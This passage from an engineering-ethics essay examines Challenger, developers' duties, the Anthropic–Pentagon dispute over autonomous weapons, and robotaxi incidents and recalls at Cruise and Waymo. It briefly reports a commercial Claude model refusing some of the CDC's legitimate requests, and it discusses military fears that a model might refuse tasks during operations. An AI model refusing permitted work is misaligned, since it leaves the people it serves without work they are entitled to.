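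The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying NASA's records and interviewing the people involved, and in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she concluded instead that they had followed the rules. Under the original design, hot gas should never have reached the O-rings. When inspectors first found a damaged ring in 1981, engineers studied it, judged that there was enough margin and recommended flying again. The next damage then looked normal by comparison. Engineers reported it, and managers discussed it at the required reviews and signed the required waivers. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, a term that also fits the Nimrod's fuel leaks.

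In her account, the engineers on the call were arguing against their own earlier judgements, because Thiokol had repeatedly certified the joint as an acceptable risk. NASA's managers were used to demanding numbers, and Boisjoly told them he could not quantify his concern and could say only that colder was worse.

Vaughan's explanation works better for the years before the launch, when people mostly gave their approval in good faith. It is less convincing for the half-hour in Utah. No rule required Lund to change his mind, and nobody had given him new data. With his remark about hats, Mason asked Lund to stop judging the question as an engineer, which the ethic forbids. If Lund had been braver, he might have saved the crew that night, but he could not have undone five years in which each damaged ring had made the next one easier to accept.

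Learned software makes this kind of drift easy. Suppose the taxi's detector misses one wheelchair user in 1,000 at its first launch, 1.2 after a retraining and 1.4 after the next. If each release only has to be about as good as the last, the rate could double within a few months without anyone making a decision that looked reckless. With fixed error limits, like those suggested earlier for review boards, somebody would at least have to ask for an exception.

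Boisjoly and McDonald told the Rogers Commission what had happened. Thiokol demoted McDonald, then put him in charge of redesigning the joint after members of Congress protested. Boisjoly's colleagues shunned him, and he left in poor health.

### Does the ethic bind AI developers?

American states license engineers who offer their services to the public, such as those who design bridges. Engineers who sign plans for an unsafe bridge can lose their licence. But most states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, including many who design cars and weapons, and software developers hardly ever need a licence. The national council that sets licensing exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and ended it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

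The ACM argued in 1999 that licensing software engineers was premature and would do little to improve software quality. This objection is even stronger for machine learning. An exam can test whether someone knows how to calculate the load on a beam, but engineers have no agreed method for showing that a pedestrian detector is safe. But licensing also gives engineers a protection that developers of learned software lack. A licensed engineer who is told to sign off on a design can refuse because signing would risk her career, which is a reason her manager can understand.

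The existing codes also can't bind an AI company as a whole. NSPE explains that its code applies to "real persons", who perform engineering services and set policy inside businesses. An AI developer who joins none of these associations hasn't promised to follow their codes, but the moral reason for the ethic still applies to him. People in the street can't inspect the detector that determines whether a car will brake for them, so they depend on those who can.

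Many developers seem to accept this in principle. In Stack Overflow's 2018 survey of programmers, nearly 60 per cent said they would not write code for a purpose they considered extremely unethical, fewer than 5 per cent said they would, and the rest said it depended. Acting on such views is harder. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 people about their ethical concerns, which included military work and surveillance. Even engineers in seemingly strong positions often lacked the power to resolve their concerns. Some worried about money or their jobs, and others worked for organisations that had no incentive to listen. The sample was not random, so the study is better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how common they are.

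### Protection for people who speak

A developer who does speak up may have some legal protection, depending on where she works. Federal law protects employees of car makers who report safety defects, and since 2015 the government has been able to pay them a share of large fines. In 2021 it paid more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer. Employees of defence contractors are protected if they report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" connected with a contract, but they generally must report it to particular officials, such as an inspector general or a member of Congress.

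California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks at companies that develop the most powerful models. But the risks it covers are catastrophes that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A detector flaw that causes vehicles to hit wheelchair users one at a time would not reach that threshold.

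These laws mainly help after an employer has retaliated. A formal channel for dissent can help earlier, while the decision is still open. NASA strengthened its channel after losing Columbia. A person can accept a decision, support it despite disagreeing, or file a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, both sides write down the facts they agree on and where they differ, then take the document to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal up to the head of the agency. On the night before Challenger's launch, this process would have taken Boisjoly's objection past Mulloy to the people who never heard it.

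The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has two channels for dissent. Staff can refuse to concur with a document before the agency issues it, and their reasons go on file with it. Someone who disagrees with an established position can submit a "differing professional opinion", which a small panel examines. The dissenter can propose candidates for one of the panel's seats, which is valuable because a panel made up entirely of the people who made the original decision would be unlikely to reverse it.

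These procedures don't remove the pressure on the dissenter, who still needs a good appraisal from a manager she has embarrassed, much as Boeing's authorised reviewers did. But a form with three options makes silence harder to mistake for agreement. A company that retrains its detector every month could adopt the same procedure with little effort, provided a dissent reached somebody who could delay the release.

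### Making a weapon safe and refusing to make it

Most engineers on the Navy's weapon safety boards don't object to weapons. They want a missile to explode at the target and nowhere else, and sailors are alive because of their work. The NSPE code gives them no reason to stop. It requires engineers to withdraw from work that fails engineering standards, but it doesn't mention weapons.

Some people refuse to work on weapons at all. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and argued that Google should not be in the business of war. They did not claim that the software was faulty. Google let the contract expire the following year, and the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. Such a refusal keeps the engineer out of work she thinks is wrong, but it may leave the weapon to people who worry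 less about its mistakes.

A narrower refusal comes from people who are willing to build weapons but think a particular technology isn't ready to be used in them. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, took this position on fully autonomous weapons in a dispute with the Pentagon in 2026.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Their contracts always ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 then required such a clause in the department's AI contracts.

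On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make these systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted. His objection to mass surveillance rested instead mostly on democratic values and gaps in the law.

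The Pentagon's main reason was that the armed forces, not a supplier, should decide how to use lawful technology. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, said Anthropic told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. The Pentagon also feared that a model might refuse a task during an operation and that people might die as a result. Thayer (2026) defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

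Both sides were making arguments about safety. If soldiers rely on a system to detect an incoming attack, a refusal at the wrong moment could kill them, and a false alarm could kill a passer-by. But the contract terms could not have caused such a refusal by themselves. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, enforce its policy by technical means, or change or shut down a model once deployed. A model's training can still affect which tasks it will perform, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention discovered in 2025 when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

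The two sides may have disagreed less in practice than in public. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose. In April, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reported that no advanced AI model was publicly known to be in use within an autonomous weapon. The dispute was therefore over who could rule out a use that neither side was planning. The Pentagon's own approval rules, in Directive 3000.09, offered another way to settle whether such a weapon was ready, but they leave that judgement entirely to the department.

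On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, which can exclude it from defence contracts, and did so under two different laws. Anthropic challenged both designations, with opposite results:

| Court | Law | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court, California, 27 August | Applies to the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | For Anthropic: the designation broke the law and unconstitutionally punished the company for its public criticism |
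| Federal appeals court, Washington, 25 September | Applies to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one: no hostile intent was necessary, and the order followed from a refused contract term, not from criticism |

The dissenting judge in Washington thought the second law required malicious intent as well, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough for an autonomous weapon.

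On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that such requests rarely succeed. In the meantime, the California ruling blocks one designation and the other remains in force.

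Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic says its exclusion after the refusal has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, a figure that no court has confirmed. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) cites the department's technology chief as saying that 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by September. Hegseth had told the company in February that he had other suppliers who had never raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. Some employees of OpenAI and Google nevertheless filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

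Anthropic's position on weapons is closer to the engineering ethic than the Maven letter was, because it rests on a testable claim about reliability. But Amodei gave no error rates in his public statement, so outside engineers can't use it to check the claim. A company also has commercial interests and a reputation to protect, which is one reason professional codes address individuals. And an official who calls a use lawful hasn't shown that the software can do it safely. Both sides would have learned more about the weapon from joint tests, with results they had to accept, than they did from the lawsuits.

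### Does "the public" include the other side's civilians?

Amodei wrote that Anthropic would not knowingly provide a product that endangered "America's warfighters and civilians". He did not mention foreign civilians there, although they are the people most likely to be near an American autonomous weapon in a war. The NSPE code doesn't define "the public". The ACM code comes closer to doing so, since members are supposed to recognise that all people have a stake in computing.

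In *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991), the philosopher Michael Davis defined the public as people who are vulnerable to an engineer's work because they lack the information, technical knowledge or time to protect themselves. He counted Challenger's crew as part of the public because nobody had told them about the O-rings. A farmer who lives beside the depot fence fits the definition at least as well, since he can't inspect the sentry gun's classifier. His nationality doesn't affect how vulnerable he is.

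One objection is that no one could build weapons under such a duty, because even lawful attacks sometimes kill civilians. Another is that an engineer who works for her country's army owes more to its soldiers than to strangers. Both objections have some force. The law of war allows a commander to accept some risk to civilians if it is not excessive compared with the military advantage, and the engineer can't make that decision for him. But the commander and the lawyers who review the gun need to know its error rate. Measuring that rate, and reporting it even when it is embarrassing, is ordinary engineering work. The test images therefore need to show the people who live near the gun, with their usual clothes and tools.

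## Oversight after launch: incident reports, software changes and recalls

Some faults appear only in traffic, so a company that runs driverless cars takes on three more duties at launch. It must report incidents candidly, including embarrassing details. It must reassess safety before each software change, which is called change control. And after correcting a fault, it must check that the correction worked.

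### What American rules require

Car makers certify their own vehicles, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, can investigate them afterwards. NHTSA wrote most of its standards for cars with human drivers, so they cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, not how well software drives.

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. They now have five days to report the more serious ones, including any in which the car hits a pedestrian. On 23 January 2026 a child ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car hit her. The car had been travelling at 17 mph before it braked, and the child had minor injuries, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Waymo told the regulator the same day and filed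 the required report on 28 January, as NHTSA (2026) noted when it opened an investigation.

This reporting order covers only crashes. If a driverless car passes a school bus while children are getting off and hits nobody, the order doesn't require the company to report it.

In a recall, a manufacturer formally declares that its product has a safety defect and explains how it will fix the defect. Owners of ordinary cars often have to visit a garage, but a robotaxi company can send new software to its whole fleet. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its driving software because cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. All the affected cars already had a temporary fix when Waymo filed the notice with NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Companies start many recalls themselves, but NHTSA can also order one. If the agency doubts that an earlier recall solved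 the problem, it can open an investigation called a recall query.

The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it can't fine a company or order a recall. It is also slow. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report on that case to take 12 to 24 months, during which a robotaxi company might change its software many times. But the NTSB can criticise regulators as well as companies, since it had no part in their decisions.

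### Cybercab and Zoox: two routes to the road

Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla certified that the car meets federal standards, and didn't ask for an exemption from the rules that refer to those parts. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, whose vehicle also lacks a steering wheel, asked NHTSA for an exemption and in July 2026 received approval for limited commercial use. *Zoox asked NHTSA for permission and got it* (Stan, 2026) reports that NHTSA is now examining how Tesla certified up to 1,000 Cybercabs. The agency opened the investigation one day after the car's launch in Austin, Texas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

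Tesla's route is the normal one for car makers. NHTSA has also proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that only software can drive, so leaving out the pedal may soon be legal anyway. But Tesla decided for itself how rules written for human drivers apply to a driverless car. The regulator began checking that decision when passengers could already ride in the car, whereas Zoox had to make its case first.

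Both routes are mainly about equipment. A company could convince NHTSA that its car doesn't need a brake pedal and still release software that brakes too late, so the duties after launch are just as important for Zoox as for Tesla.

### Cruise: what the company left out

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors, seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. A human driver in another car hit the woman first and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over, as its engineers had designed it to do after such a collision. It dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

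Pulling over is often sensible because it clears the road, but it is dangerous when the software has lost track of a person the car has just hit. A HAZOP team might have found that hazard by asking what happens if the car moves "too early" after a collision. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change this behaviour.

When Cruise employees met officials from several agencies on 3 October, the company already knew about the dragging, but the employees didn't mention it. They planned to let officials see it in a video of the crash, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some of the meetings. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA and its statements to journalists. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented the safety of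 its technology.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In a report that Cruise published in January 2024, the lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. They did not find that employees had set out to deceive officials. The firm had little financial independence because Cruise was paying for the work, but it still criticised Cruise. Federal prosecutors were harsher, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation.

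| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million, plus extra reporting and a plan to improve compliance |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000, in an agreement that deferred prosecution |

These penalties total about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi service. GM cited cost and growing competition, so the crash doesn't fully explain the decision, but losing the permits had already kept Cruise's driverless taxis off California's roads for more than a year. A company that weighed only the likely fines might conclude that hiding an incident was worth the risk, but the threat of losing its permits gives it a much stronger reason to be honest.

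Showing officials the video, even if it had played perfectly, would have been a poor substitute for telling them that the car had dragged a woman 20 feet. Reviewers can easily miss a detail that nobody points out, which is why weapon safety boards ask for test anomalies in writing.

### Waymo's update and the school buses

All 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped for such buses and then drove on while children were still getting on or off.

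Waymo explained the fault in its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that helped them avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users were about to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way and should move. The feature had not caused this behaviour before this release.

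| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the new software, which reaches much of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it, in the first incident that Waymo later links to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report about a car in Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves an urgent fix |
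| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix |
| 20 November | Austin's school district asks Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall for 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A remote agent wrongly tells a car that a bus has no active signals |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query |

Like the loss of Mars Polar Lander, these incidents came from an interaction between parts that could each look reasonable alone. Good change control would have included a list of every feature that used the predictions. Engineers could then have run the new software on recorded encounters with stopped school buses and checked whether the car stayed still. The recall notice contains no explanation of how the release got through Waymo's tests.

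Waymo's monitoring worked better. It picked up the incident of 22 September, for which nobody issued a citation, and in October engineers noticed that such incidents were becoming more common and found the cause. Still, eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the last car getting the fix. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week when the regulator opened its investigation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites that mileage as one reason to expect other incidents like the one in Atlanta.

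Waymo filed the recall more than three weeks after it had finished installing the fix. The head of NHTSA's defects office had asked on 24 November, in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), whether Waymo planned to file one, and Waymo's Safety Board decided to do so on 2 December. A company should be able to install an urgent fix before officials review it, because waiting would leave a dangerous fault on the road. But then people outside the company might not check the fix until it is in every car.

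### The agent who answered "No"

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on the other side of the road. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent in Michigan, a person who advises the software from an office. The agent answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out.

No crash occurred. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the Waymo car and five vehicles with human drivers passed the bus. The Waymo car had been the first to stop, and four of the others passed before the agent answered. Without the agent's answer, the Waymo car might have been the only one of the six to obey the law.

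If the agent wrongly answers "No", the car can drive past children who are crossing the road, whereas a wrong "Yes" only delays an empty car for a minute. Engineers could require two agents to agree before the car moves, or make the car wait whenever its cameras still show a stop arm. NTSB investigators haven't yet explained why the agent was wrong. They would need to know what the agent could see and how long the agent had to answer, as with the sentry gun's operator.

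This incident also makes the fix harder to judge. Waymo had changed the software so that its cars would no longer prioritize keeping out of a bus's way over staying still, but that change could have worked perfectly without preventing an agent from giving a wrong answer.

School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation raised concerns about how driverless car companies use remote assistance.

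### Should Waymo have stopped at pick-up times?

By 20 November 2025, the Austin Independent School District had counted 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo stated in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district's letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

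Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. It had some reasonable arguments. The hours totalled more than eight a day, including both rush hours, and many passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead. No driver, human or automated, can guarantee that they will always obey the law. Human drivers illegally passed Austin's school buses thousands of times a year, and none of the Waymo incidents had caused a collision.

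The district still had the better argument in November. It had a recording of a near miss, and its own count showed that illegal passes were continuing after a letter meant to reassure it. Some of the cars involved may not have had the fix yet, because Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November, but the district couldn't have known that. Waymo could also have offered a narrower restriction, such as avoiding streets with bus stops at those times until the count had stayed at zero for a few weeks. It did something similar the following May, when it took its cars off freeways while engineers looked for the cause of another fault.

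### Did the fix work?

In December 2025 Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Reports of illegal passes continued, and the NTSB added another Austin incident, from 25 March 2026, to its inquiries, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

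On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query because most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and is meant to establish whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that the company also welcomed further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time. By 20 November neither agency appeared to have published a conclusion.

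"Most incidents came after the fix" sounds damning, but the period after the fix was much longer. NHTSA hasn't given the totals, so suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 30 in about 36 school weeks afterwards:

| Period | Incidents | School weeks | Incidents per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 9 | 2.2 |
| After | 30 | 36 | 0.8 |

In this example, 60 per cent of the incidents came after the fix, yet the weekly number fell by more than 60 per cent. If the fleet had grown and Waymo's cars were meeting more school buses each week, the improvement per encounter would be even larger. The real numbers could be much worse. Either way, illegal passes continued after the update.

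Waymo's own evidence is limited too. Someone has to notice an incident and decide to issue a citation, and no one issued one after the first known incident in September 2025. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

### Incidents without encounters

The district counted about 1.5 illegal passes a week by Waymo's cars in Austin, but the failure rate can't be calculated without knowing how often the cars meet a stopped school bus, and that number is missing. The rate would be about one in 100 if they met 150 stopped buses a week, and about one in 2,000 if they met 3,000.

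The same number is needed to tell whether the cars do better than human drivers. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that Austin's school transport director put illegal passes at a little over 7,000, down from more than 10,000 a year. If the lower figure is also for a year, it comes to about 190 a week in a 36-week school year, and Waymo's 1.5 a week is roughly 0.8 per cent of that. Waymo's cars therefore did better than average that autumn only if they made up more than 0.8 per cent of the vehicles that met stopped buses, and outsiders can't tell whether they did.

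On 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Waymo could be fined up to $27,874 a day for each failure to answer, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of failures. No answer appears to be public.

Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week nationwide, so it could have tested the fix quickly. Suppose its cars failed once in 1,000 encounters before the update. Under the rule of three used earlier for test miles, about 3,000 encounters without a failure would be good evidence that the rate had fallen. The fleet might collect those in a week or two. The company would have to check its recordings of every encounter instead of waiting for citations. It should also count difficult encounters separately, such as a bus on the far side of a wide road,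 because thousands of easy ones could hide a weakness in handling them.

Even without encounter counts, a few incidents can be very informative. One illegal pass disproves a claim that the cars always stop, and the January recording revealed a cause that no average could have shown. But a raw count depends on how closely the cars are monitored. The bus in the January incident had cameras to record passing vehicles, and a city without them would probably report fewer incidents even if the cars behaved just as badly.

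An entry in the crash reports also does not mean that the driverless car was at fault. One report, reposted as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes a Waymo car in Austin that had stopped to let a passenger out and was in a collision with a passing bus. This still counts as a Waymo crash. Unlike the crash rates discussed earlier, a list of incidents gives readers nothing to compare it with.

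### California's freeway ban

Waymo has had a similar problem with roadworks. In May 2024 NHTSA asked the company about several kinds of incident, including cars driving into construction zones. The investigation ended after Waymo updated its software, according to Baron's article *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

In spring 2026 Waymo cars entered closed construction zones on freeways. The company suspended freeway rides in May and decided on 8 June to issue a recall, before it had finished a remedy. Freeway rides resumed in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). On 5 November three Waymo cars entered another closed construction zone, on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco.

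California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November and confirmed the ban publicly on 17 November. The DMV called their freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KPBS's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo pointed out that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, but it also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets, while continuing to test there with people behind the wheel. Its cars still operate on ordinary streets in California.

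California's order requires Waymo to show that its corrections work before its cars can return to the freeway. In the federal recall query, the cars can keep driving past schools while NHTSA decides whether the correction was adequate. The state's approach is stricter and will cost Waymo business, especially trips to airports. It is justified here because one set of corrections had already failed. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective actions in response to similar incidents in May.

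Deciding what counts as proof will be harder. Closed construction zones are probably much rarer than school buses, so Waymo can't just wait for a few thousand encounters. It could build mock closures on a test track, varying the cones, signs and lighting, and replay the incidents from May and November in simulation. The DMV would learn more if it chose some of the layouts itself and kept them secret until test day.

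## Which lessons carry over from older safety-critical fields

California's officials have little precedent for deciding when a robotaxi company has proved that a correction works. Engineers and regulators in aviation and nuclear power have faced similar decisions for decades, so their practices are worth studying. People who favor copying those practices argue that hazard analysis, independent review, trained supervisors and a strong sense of professional duty made flying and nuclear power safe. They conclude that the same practices will make driverless cars and AI weapons safe, because these resemble aircraft and reactors in the ways that matter.

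The comparison between AI and older safety-critical fields holds only partly, but it is still worth making. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics object that AI has many civilian uses, is hard to detect and comes largely from private companies. Hatz replies that it is useful to learn why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

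### What made flying and nuclear power safe

The National Academies put the fatality risk of commercial jet travel in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, someone who flew once a day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the process behind this record into eight steps. Engineers describe the system's environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards and write safety requirements. They check that those requirements cover all the hazards, specify how the system will work, and build and verify it. Finally, they assemble the argument that it is safe. The verification methods are basic, mainly code reviews, automated code analysis and testing. They are slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to do them.

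It also helped that regulators could ground unsafe aircraft, that manufacturers faced lawsuits after a crash, and that designs changed slowly while airlines built up decades of experience. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, credits shared accident reports with helping commercial aviation solve the problems that came with new automation in the 1990s.

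These practices depended on one another, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. An accident report is most useful if next year's aircraft resembles this year's, and a reviewer's refusal means little unless a regulator or customer backs it up. The practices often failed where that support was weak, as with the hazard analysis by the Therac-25's maker, the Nimrod's safety case and Boeing's authorised reviewers for the 737 MAX.

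Leveson (2019) explains in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* that nuclear weapon designers also relied on simple designs, preventing accidental nuclear explosions with mechanical devices rather than software. They followed three principles. Isolation keeps stray electricity away from the detonators, incompatibility means that only a signal unlike anything in nature can arm the weapon, and inoperability means that vital parts stop working in a fire or crash before the other protections fail.

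Physics can provide even stronger protection. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a civilian reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. That is a much better argument than a calculation showing that such an explosion is unlikely. A learned classifier has no comparable limit, but the machine around it can have one. A steel stop on the sentry gun's mount could prevent it from turning towards a road, whatever the classifier outputs.

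Careful software development can also work very well. Leveson describes the space shuttle's flight software as having extraordinarily few errors, which she attributes to detailed requirements, realistic testing, NASA's close control and experts who stayed with the project. But good software could not prevent the loss of two shuttles, one to an O-ring that failed in the cold and the other to a piece of foam that struck the wing.

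### How aircraft, driverless cars and AI weapons differ

The six differences below affect how well the older practices work:

| | Civil aircraft | Driverless cars | AI weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Engineers can specify most functions, such as holding an altitude | Engineers can specify when the car must stop, but not what every pedestrian looks like | Engineers can specify where and when a weapon may fire, but not what every attacker looks like |
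| Determinism | Conventional flight software is largely predictable | Learned components can react unexpectedly to new scenes | The same problem, plus random variation if the weapon uses generative AI |
| Rate of change | Slow, with certification of new designs | Software can change many times a year | Software may have to change quickly to keep up with an enemy |
| Adversary | Sabotage is rare | Some people may try to confuse the cars | An enemy looks for weaknesses |
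| Incident data | The industry shares accident reports | Companies must report crashes but share few lessons | Armed forces keep many failures secret |
| Who bears the harm | Mainly passengers and crew | Passengers and other road users | Soldiers and civilians, including foreign ones |

The National Academies explain part of the problem with specification by distinguishing closed worlds, which engineers have fully mapped and modelled, from open worlds, where new things keep turning up. An airliner operates in something fairly close to a closed world because it flies between known airports with trained pilots. City streets and battlefields are open worlds.

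Cummings calls a system completely deterministic if it always produces the same output for the same input. A trained pedestrian detector can meet that definition, because the same image will produce the same result. But a camera on a moving car almost never records exactly the same image twice, so reviewers should ask how much the result changes when the scene changes slightly. Repeating the same test would not show this.

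For weapons, the most important difference from older safety-critical fields is that an enemy can deliberately exploit a weakness. A rare weakness in an airliner causes trouble only when the weather or a worn part happens to expose it. Suppose a sentry gun fails to detect one attacker in 1,000 during tests, and the ones it misses are always crawling under a foil blanket. Once an enemy learns about the blanket, every attacker will bring one, and the failure rate from the tests will no longer predict how often the gun fails in use.

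The people who face the danger also differ. The people who build and operate a remote gun don't face the danger it poses to the farmer next door, whereas pilots share the risk with their passengers. The National Academies note that even the same aircraft may have a different tolerable level of risk in military use. Bloomfield and Rushby treat setting this level as a political question about who benefits and who is at risk.

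Engineers can easily leave some of those people out of the analysis. Dobbe describes a scandal in which Dutch officials, relying partly on an automated risk classification system, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. He argues that the designers should have considered what a false accusation would do to a family. The equivalent mistake for the sentry gun would be a hazard analysis that included the capture of the depot but not the death of a passer-by.

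Driverless cars are closer to airliners than AI weapons are. They change faster than airliners, but their operators can learn from millions of ordinary journeys and from crashes that become public. An army may have few real encounters to learn from, and its next enemy may behave quite differently from the last.

### Test harder, or leave AI out?

Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, prefers better testing to a general ban on AI in weapons. Her evidence is 2023 data on driverless car crashes in San Francisco. In half of the crashes, another vehicle hit the driverless car from behind, possibly because the car had braked for an obstacle that did not exist. Another 33 per cent followed unexpected actions by other people. Missed detections accounted for 10 per cent and poor planning for 7 per cent. Cummings writes that developers had anticipated only missed detections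 and poor planning, and discovered the more common problems on real roads.

She is concerned that rear-end crashes make up such a high share of driverless cars' crashes, when the share for human drivers is only about 30 per cent. But if driverless cars have fewer crashes of other kinds, rear-end crashes will make up more of the total even if the cars brake no more often than people do. Some of the cars may also have braked for something real. The figures are better evidence for her other point, that engineers who test only in simulation will miss failures they haven't thought of.

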